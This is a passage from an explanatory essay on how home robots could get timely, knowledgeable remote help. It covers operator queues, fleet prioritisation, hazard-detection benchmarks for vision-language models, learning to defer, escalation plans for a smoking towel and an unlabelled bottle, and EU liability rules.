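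The cars' requests had a common cause, but the Erlang formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Having plenty of spare staff for an ordinary day doesn't help much when many requests arrive at once. Suppose a power cut leads 200 of the 1,000 home robots to ask for help within a few minutes. Twelve operators need 100 minutes to answer them if no other requests arrive. If ordinary requests keep coming at 100 an hour, the operators can clear only 20 of the extra ones an hour, and the backlog lasts ten hours. A large company's advantage shrinks too, since a regional storm or a faulty software update can affect thousands of its robots at once.

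Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask fewer questions. It is giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. Similarly, if 200 home robots in one district have the same problem, their maker could have one operator work out the answer and send it to all of them. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, takes cars out of service when its remote staff are stretched. A home robot's maker could postpone chores that often lead to requests until the queue is short.

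### How cars differ from homes

Waymo's cars mostly send requests for information, which an agent can answer with a few clicks. A home robot often needs an operator to do the job by controlling its hands, which takes minutes and makes latency matter. A ratio of one agent to 43 cars may therefore be more than enough for cars and far too low for home robots, or the reverse, depending on how often the robots request help.

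A car can also nearly always make itself safer by stopping, although the hundreds of cars that stopped in San Francisco created another danger. Waymo can suspend its whole service too, as it did that evening. Stopping the robot or suspending its service would not help with the smoking towel, because the hob would stay hot.

Homes are easier in one respect, because robots in separate homes don't get in each other's way and an operator can deal with each one separately. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

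### How often home robots might call

By Figure's own count, its robot finished 56% of tasks in trials in unfamiliar homes, having practised those kinds of task elsewhere. This gives a rough hint of how much remote help robots might need, although the trials didn't include any. Market Business News reports that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour finished only 9%, so success rates can change a great deal with training.

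Suppose each of 1,000 robots does five chores a day, spread over 14 hours, and calls an operator whenever it can't finish one. Each call still takes six minutes.

| Chores finished alone | Requests per hour | Operators busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 325 | 33 |
| 56% | 157 | 16 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 |

At 56%, the 12 operators from the earlier example couldn't keep up. The number of calls could be lower, since a robot can leave a bed unmade without asking for help, and some robots won't detect that they have failed. It could also be higher, because a robot may need help several times in one chore. But nearly all of these calls would be about laundry and cushions, and the company could leave them until a quiet hour or let the owner book a session.

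Labour costs will influence how many operators a company employs. Hindustan Times reports that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. A robot maker that did the same could afford more operators, which would shorten the queue but lengthen the delay on each movement. For the towel, this would probably save time, because a round trip from abroad adds 200 milliseconds to each of the eight waits, less than two seconds in total, while queuing for an operator can easily take a minute.

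### Which robot gets the next operator

When several robots need help and only one operator is free, the robots have to be prioritized. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Fleet-DAgger* and call it interactive fleet learning. Their system keeps updating each robot's priority and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest. A robot can rank highly because it is unsure what to do, seems likely to fail, or is already stuck. The robots learn from the help so that they need less of it later.

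Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its return on human effort, roughly the fleet's performance per unit of human work. They compared methods on 100 simulated robots and had two remote people help four real robot arms push blocks. Which robot got help made a large difference. Their best method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, mostly in simulation.

Later work tries to bring in a person before a robot fails. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu et al., 2024), each robot predicts the outcome of its next actions and calls a person if that outcome looks abnormal. As the robots improve, the system adjusts what it counts as abnormal and calls people less often.

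A home robot company would need a measure of success other than average return, because a fleet that does many routine tasks well can score very well on average even if it neglects a kitchen fire. A robot's uncertainty is also a poor guide to urgency, since it may be high when the robot is folding a fitted sheet and low when it detects a smoking towel.

For homes, the company could rank requests by how much harm a delay would do. The towel would then come before the sheet, however confident the robot was. A robot that has already turned off the hob and sees no more smoke would move down the list, so the operator could first help a robot that can't reach the knob. The unlabelled bottle would rank near the bottom because the robot has put it down and the bathroom can wait. If the queue is too long for anyone to reach the towel in time, the company's software should alert the robot at once so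 it can use the remaining seconds to call the neighbours or the fire service.

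## Does a remote operator know enough, and who else could be asked?

An operator who connects in time also has to know what the robot should do. If a pan of oil catches fire on the hob, an operator who steers the robot well but doesn't know about oil fires could pour water into the pan. The water would turn to steam and throw burning oil across the kitchen. Someone who knew about oil fires would turn off the heat and leave the pan alone, even if they could barely move the gripper.

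### What operators are hired to do

1X's job advertisements are mostly about handling the robot. *Robot Operator (Part-time)* asked for a high-school diploma and attention to detail but no technical experience, and promised full training. 1X planned to have these operators collect training data first and support customers in their homes later. *Robot Operator, Swing Shift* offers $25 to $34 an hour for similar work. *Operator, Data Collection (Swing Shift)* also asks for hand-eye coordination, body awareness and a height between 5'4" and 6', because the operators wear custom equipment. *Senior Operator, Data Collection (Day Shift)* offers higher pay and requires at least two years' experience operating robots.

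In all four, 1X expects operators to follow safety guidelines but doesn't ask for knowledge of first aid, fire safety or cleaning products, though it may teach these after hiring. It also expects operators to pass problems on, so there may be someone more knowledgeable they can ask. Still, the "expert" in Expert Mode seems to mean someone skilled at operating NEO.

Driving a robot takes skill. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells recordings of such movements to robot makers. He still often spills, and he deletes the recording when he does. Deleting spills makes sense for teaching a robot to pour, but an operator or a robot that learns only from clean pours gets little practice at dealing with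 a spill. Encord expects its operators to take over robots that get stuck in customers' buildings, and it may later move this work to places with lower wages.

*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) suggests that 1X sell NEO as a body for remote workers, such as a "remote maid". Someone who has cleaned bathrooms for years would be more likely to know about bleach and limescale remover than someone hired for hand-eye coordination. The cleaner would have to learn to operate the robot, but a company could pair her with operators who already can.

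Residents may also misjudge an answer if they don't know who is talking. When a reporter visited the home of 1X's chief executive, a technician in the basement spoke for NEO and guided some of its actions, according to The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*. A resident who hears the robot say "that should be fine" may assume it has looked up the chemicals, when an operator is only guessing.

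### What the operator can't sense

A person standing in the bathroom would smell chlorine, but NEO has no gas detector, so the operator wouldn't know until somebody coughed or complained.

1X doesn't list a temperature sensor for NEO either. A ceramic hob can stay hot enough to burn somebody for several minutes after the robot turns it off, and it may look no different from a cold one. Many hobs have a warning light, but it helps only if the operator sees it and knows what it means.

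A remote operator may not be able to feel what the robot's hands touch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their grip. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* points out that an ordinary headset and controllers don't let the operator feel whether something is soft or fragile, and suggests that operators probably rely on sight alone. The robot could estimate a bottle's weight from the effort in its arm and show it to the operator, who could then judge how full the bottle is but not what is in it.

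1X seems to know that video isn't enough. In its job listing *Software Engineer, Teleoperation*, 1X sought an engineer to find ways of showing operators the robot and its surroundings "beyond just streaming video". In a kitchen, a cheap heat camera would help by colouring hot surfaces red in the operator's picture.

Even a good picture leaves out whatever is behind the robot. NEO's two cameras are wide-angle, but they are in its head, so an operator looking closely at a stove knob may miss a toddler coming up from behind. Operators also spend much of their time working out where the robot is. In *Where Am I?* (Yanco and Drury, 2004), search-and-rescue specialists driving robots through a mock disaster site spent, on average, about 30% of their time solely on finding out where the robot was and what was around it. Rubble is harder to navigate than a kitchen, but the specialists at least knew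 what dangers to look for.

### The operator and the bottle

An operator could turn the bottle around, look for lettering moulded into its base and hold it up to the light. If the liquid is clear, it could be water, vinegar or limescale remover, and an honest operator would say that she can't identify it any better than the robot could.

She may not feel free to say so if her job is to finish chores. Suppose she answers 90% of requests and calls 80% of bottles safe, whatever is in them. With the penalties used earlier, asking her has an expected loss of about 40, compared with 10 for putting the bottle down. Her miss rate is 80% because she has nothing to base her answer on, and more practice with the headset wouldn't lower it.

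An operator can help more by getting the right people to talk to each other. The resident may not know about the reaction and may remember only that she refilled the bottle from "the green one with a lemon on it". With that clue, the operator knows what to look for and can steer the robot to the cupboard under the sink, find the green bottle and point the camera at its label. If the label lists citric acid, either a trained operator or the robot's own language model can flag that the cleaner must not be mixed with bleach.

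Any step in this chain can fail. If the resident remembers correctly 90% of the time, the operator finds the right bottle 95% of the time and the model applies the rule 99% of the time, together they identify about 85% of dangerous bottles. One bottle in twenty is dangerous, so missing 15% of those leaves a risk of about 0.8% when they find nothing wrong. That is just below the 1% limit for spraying, and the risk would exceed the limit if the resident's memory were slightly worse.

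### Relatives and emergency services

A relative may know things that nobody at the company could. A daughter who does her father's shopping may remember buying limescale remover last month, and she can tell the robot that he keeps refilling old bottles. But she may be too busy to answer, and she may be guessing about what he did with the remover after she left.

Poison centre staff know the relevant chemistry. In the United States, nurses, pharmacists and doctors answer a free national number day and night, and they deal with most of their cases without sending anyone to hospital. They also take questions from people who haven't been exposed to anything. In Britain, the national poisons service advises health professionals, and the public calls the NHS 111 line instead. But a specialist needs to know the product, so she would probably tell a caller with an unlabelled white bottle not to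 use it. A poison centre is much more useful once somebody has breathed in fumes or swallowed something, because the advice then depends partly on symptoms, which a resident can describe.

A telecare service answers alarms from older or disabled people at home, usually from a pendant or a fall sensor. The British industry's quality standard has set a target of answering 97.5% of calls within a minute. The staff normally have a file on each customer that lists health problems, relatives' numbers and who holds a key. They are probably the best people for a robot to call first if it has found somebody on the floor. But a minute is too long to wait in the case of the towel, and the staff are trained mainly to help people in trouble, not to deal with chemicals.

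The fire service is the right one to call about flames, but it can't arrive within a minute to turn off a hob. In England, crews take roughly eight minutes on average to reach a house fire. Calling early limits the damage if the robot and everybody else fail to prevent a fire. The robot could also give more information than an ordinary alarm, by reporting that it can see smoke, in which room, and whether anybody is inside.

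A remote operator may have trouble reporting a fire to the right dispatcher, because a 911 call from another state reaches a dispatcher near the caller. The problem is worse from another country, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Gatsby has cleaned an American home with an operator in Mexico. The company therefore needs each customer's address and a direct number for the local dispatcher, or the robot needs to make the call from inside the home. Cars in the EU already do something similar. New models must include a system that automatically calls the emergency number after a serious crash and sends the car's location.

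### A larger AI model as the answerer

Robot makers could also have the robot send its question to a larger model in the cloud, which is available at all hours and can reply in seconds. Like the robot's own model, it can probably answer questions about the chemistry, but it may miss a danger nobody has mentioned.

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on photographs, generated images and short videos of indoor scenes. Depending on the question, the models had to say whether a scene contained any hazard, choose among four descriptions, or list the hazards themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 80.0 out of 100 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4. They were almost level at listing hazards, so the gap came from the other two question types. Gemini got only 34% of the yes-or-no questions right, perhaps because it saw danger in ordinary rooms. A robot that did this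 would raise many unnecessary alarms.

These scores are better evidence about the towel than about the bottle, because the dataset contains few hazards involving cleaning chemicals. Yu and colleagues counted 12,720 hazards in all, of which 1,153 were unattended cookers, 252 were flammable things near heat, and only 34 involved cleaning chemicals. Both models are also from 2025, and GPT-4o drafted the answer key and graded the open questions.

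Models do much worse when they have to find the danger themselves. In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) put models in a simulated home and gave them up to 20 steps to walk, turn, look around and report hazards. For comparison, one person did 50 of the 1,000 tasks. The table shows the share of hazards that the person and each model found. A fire hazard here meant something flammable close to heat, such as curtains beside a lit stove.

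| Inspector | Fire hazards | Dangerous things in a child's reach | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18% | 4% | 19% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 8% | 0.3% | 18% |

Newer models may do better, and simulated kitchens don't look much like real ones. The models also did poorly partly because they explored little. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot. When Yao and colleagues prevented it from walking, its overall score, which combines hazards found with false reports, fell only from 30.8 to 28.4, so it had made little use of being able to walk.

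To build the test, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 ten good views of each staged hazard, told it what the hazard was meant to be, and kept only the hazards it confirmed. It still missed 91% of the fire hazards in the test, where nobody pointed them out. A robot that sends a close-up and asks "Is this cloth touching a hot ring?" should get a better answer than one that sends a picture of the kitchen and asks if everything is all right, but it can only ask the specific question if it has already noticed the cloth.

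Neither test covers harm the robot itself might do. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a different project despite the name, tests whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions in generated videos. Some of the dangers come from American hospital injury reports. The benchmark's list of rooms includes bathrooms, bedrooms and balconies, but no kitchen.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second opinion is worth little if it is wrong whenever the first one is. Let m₁ be the robot's miss rate, m₂ the larger model's, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The chance that both miss a danger is:

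m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two models each miss 30% of dangers and their misses are unrelated, 9% of dangers are missed by both. That rises to about 22% if their misses have a correlation of 0.6, and if they always miss the same dangers, the second model adds nothing.

Different models may miss the same hazards. Yao and colleagues describe a "shared deficiency" in recognising risk, since all the models did badly on falling objects and things within a child's reach. They didn't check whether the models missed the same individual hazards, though, and two models can each miss 80% of a category without missing exactly the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers question by question, but on text rather than pictures. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the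 time. More accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

The larger model is most useful when it gets information the robot's own model didn't use, such as a heat image, a close-up from another angle, or the resident's remark about the lemon. A smoke alarm is much cruder than either model, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same towel.

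### Learning whom to ask

So far, the designer decides who gets which question, but a robot could learn this from examples. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced a method called learning to defer. Older systems passed a case to a person when the model was unsure. Learning to defer trains the model to also take into account how good the person is, since passing on a hard case doesn't help if the person finds it even harder.

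Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when the only aim is to be right as often as possible. The model should defer on a case x when

P(the expert is right about x) > P(the model's best answer to x is right)

They train one model that can give any of the normal answers or an extra one, "defer". For each training case, they need x, the true answer y and the expert's answer m. The model learns by minimising

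−log p(y) − [m = y] log p(defer)

where p is the probability the model gives to each output, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes the model towards the true answer. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases like those the expert got right.

If the robot has several answerers, it can compare how likely each one is to be right on a given question. It should learn to ask the resident what is in a bottle and the larger model what the contents react with. A household would also want the robot to compare cost and availability, because an answerer who is right 99% of the time but doesn't reply until the next day can't help with the towel.

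The best choice also depends on how many requests the operator can handle. Suppose two robots need help and only one operator is free. She would get either robot's problem right 95% of the time. The resident with the first robot would be right 90% of the time, and the resident with the second only 30%. If each request were considered separately, both would go to the operator, but it is much better to have her help the second robot and leave the first to its resident. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this kind of problem, tested on bank-fraud cases. The system estimates each expert's chance of error, then assigns a whole batch of cases at once so that nobody gets more than they can handle. It needs only one expert's answer for each training case, while many earlier methods needed every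 expert's.

A company that runs home robots rarely learns whether an answer about what was in a bottle was correct, whereas a bank eventually finds out which applications were fraudulent. Yu and colleagues sort indoor hazards into 64 types, so the company would need 16,000 answers of known correctness to have 50 for each type from each of five kinds of answerer. It could collect many of these using staged photographs, but they can't test whether a resident remembers filling her own bottle.

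Learning to defer looks most promising for choosing who should help with frequent, harmless problems, such as a jammed drawer. For fire and poison, the designer should write by hand the order in which the robot asks people for help.

### An order for the bottle

The robot first puts the bottle out of a child's reach, so the remaining steps are not urgent. It then asks whoever is most likely to have filled it what is in it and how they know. If they name a product, the robot checks it against a fixed list of dangerous combinations, and uses the larger model for anything not on the list. If they only partly remember, an operator can help look for the original packaging. The robot contacts the poison centre only if somebody has been exposed.

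The order fails if a previous tenant left the bottle behind, because nobody on the list can know what is in it, even if they answer promptly. The robot should then stop asking and suggest that the owner take the bottle to a hazardous-waste collection point.

A worse failure can happen if the robot keeps going down the list until somebody says "safe". If five people know nothing about the bottle and each has a 40% chance of saying it's probably fine, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. A long list can therefore be more dangerous than a short one. A later "safe" should count only if it comes with a fact that the earlier answerers didn't have, and the robot should tell each new person what the others have said, including who said no.

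### An order for the towel

Here the robot acts first and contacts people at the same time, because going through them in turn would use up the minute.

| Time since the smoke | What the robot does | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 seconds | Turns off the hob and warns everybody at home aloud | The maker has blocked the cooker controls |
| Also from 0 seconds | Alerts the residents and an operator | Phones in coat pockets, no free operator, or no emergency access |
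| 20 seconds | Calls the fire service if the towel is still smoking | The robot can't make the call, or the network is down |
| Any flames | Tells people to leave, and shuts the kitchen door if it can | Somebody can't walk, or goes back in |

An operator who does connect may still be unable to move the towel. Bernt Børnich has said that NEO can't pick up hot things, according to Road to VR. A household with NEO therefore shouldn't count on the operator to do more than turn the knob, and the robot may not be allowed to do even that. The ring stays hot after the robot turns it off, so the towel may keep smoking, and the robot shouldn't cancel the other alerts right away.

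The robot waits 20 seconds before calling the fire service, as a compromise between avoiding false alarms and responding quickly. It can avoid calling if the smoke clears or a resident removes the towel in that time. Waiting for an operator to confirm the fire could add minutes if there is a queue. Families who worry about false alarms could ask for a longer wait when they are home and can deal with a scorched towel, and no wait when they are out.

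### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This duty doesn't apply to people who use the system for purely personal purposes, so a resident can legally be the only person overseeing her robot even if she doesn't know that vinegar reacts with bleach.

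The maker has a separate duty to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and stop it. If the likely overseer is an untrained resident, a design that only a chemist could oversee would be hard to defend. When a company's operator temporarily takes control, the company is using the system in the course of its business, so the requirement for competent staff would probably apply to it. All of this depends on whether the robot's AI counts as high-risk. That depends mostly on how EU product-safety law classifies it, and some household robots may not qualify.

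The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, matters more once somebody has been hurt. Like the old rules, it makes a maker pay for injuries from a defective product even if the maker wasn't careless. It also makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and it holds makers responsible for defects caused by updates they control. An injured person who can show a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to hand over evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

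Suppose the robot asks "Can I use this bottle?", the resident says yes, and the gas injures her and a guest. The maker may argue that she was at fault, and a court can reduce her compensation if she was, but her fault can't reduce the guest's compensation. For both claims, the court will ask how safe people are entitled to expect the robot to be, including when they use it in a foreseeable way. A maker could easily have foreseen that a resident might not know which cleaners react, so a robot that treats a "yes" as permission to spray looks poorly designed, whoever gave the answer.

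It is less clear whether the directive covers a bad answer from an operator. It extends to digital services that a product needs to do one of its jobs, and a remote-control link may well be one, but an employee's mistaken advice over that link is harder to fit into that category. The injured person might have to claim under national law that the operator was careless and that the operator's employer is liable. That would mean showing what the operator saw, what the resident said and what the operator did next, which is much easier if the company kept a record.

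NEO's first owners are in the United States, where neither law applies. 1X doesn't expect to deliver to other countries before 2027, as SMARTmania reports, so any NEO it sells in the EU should fall under the new directive.
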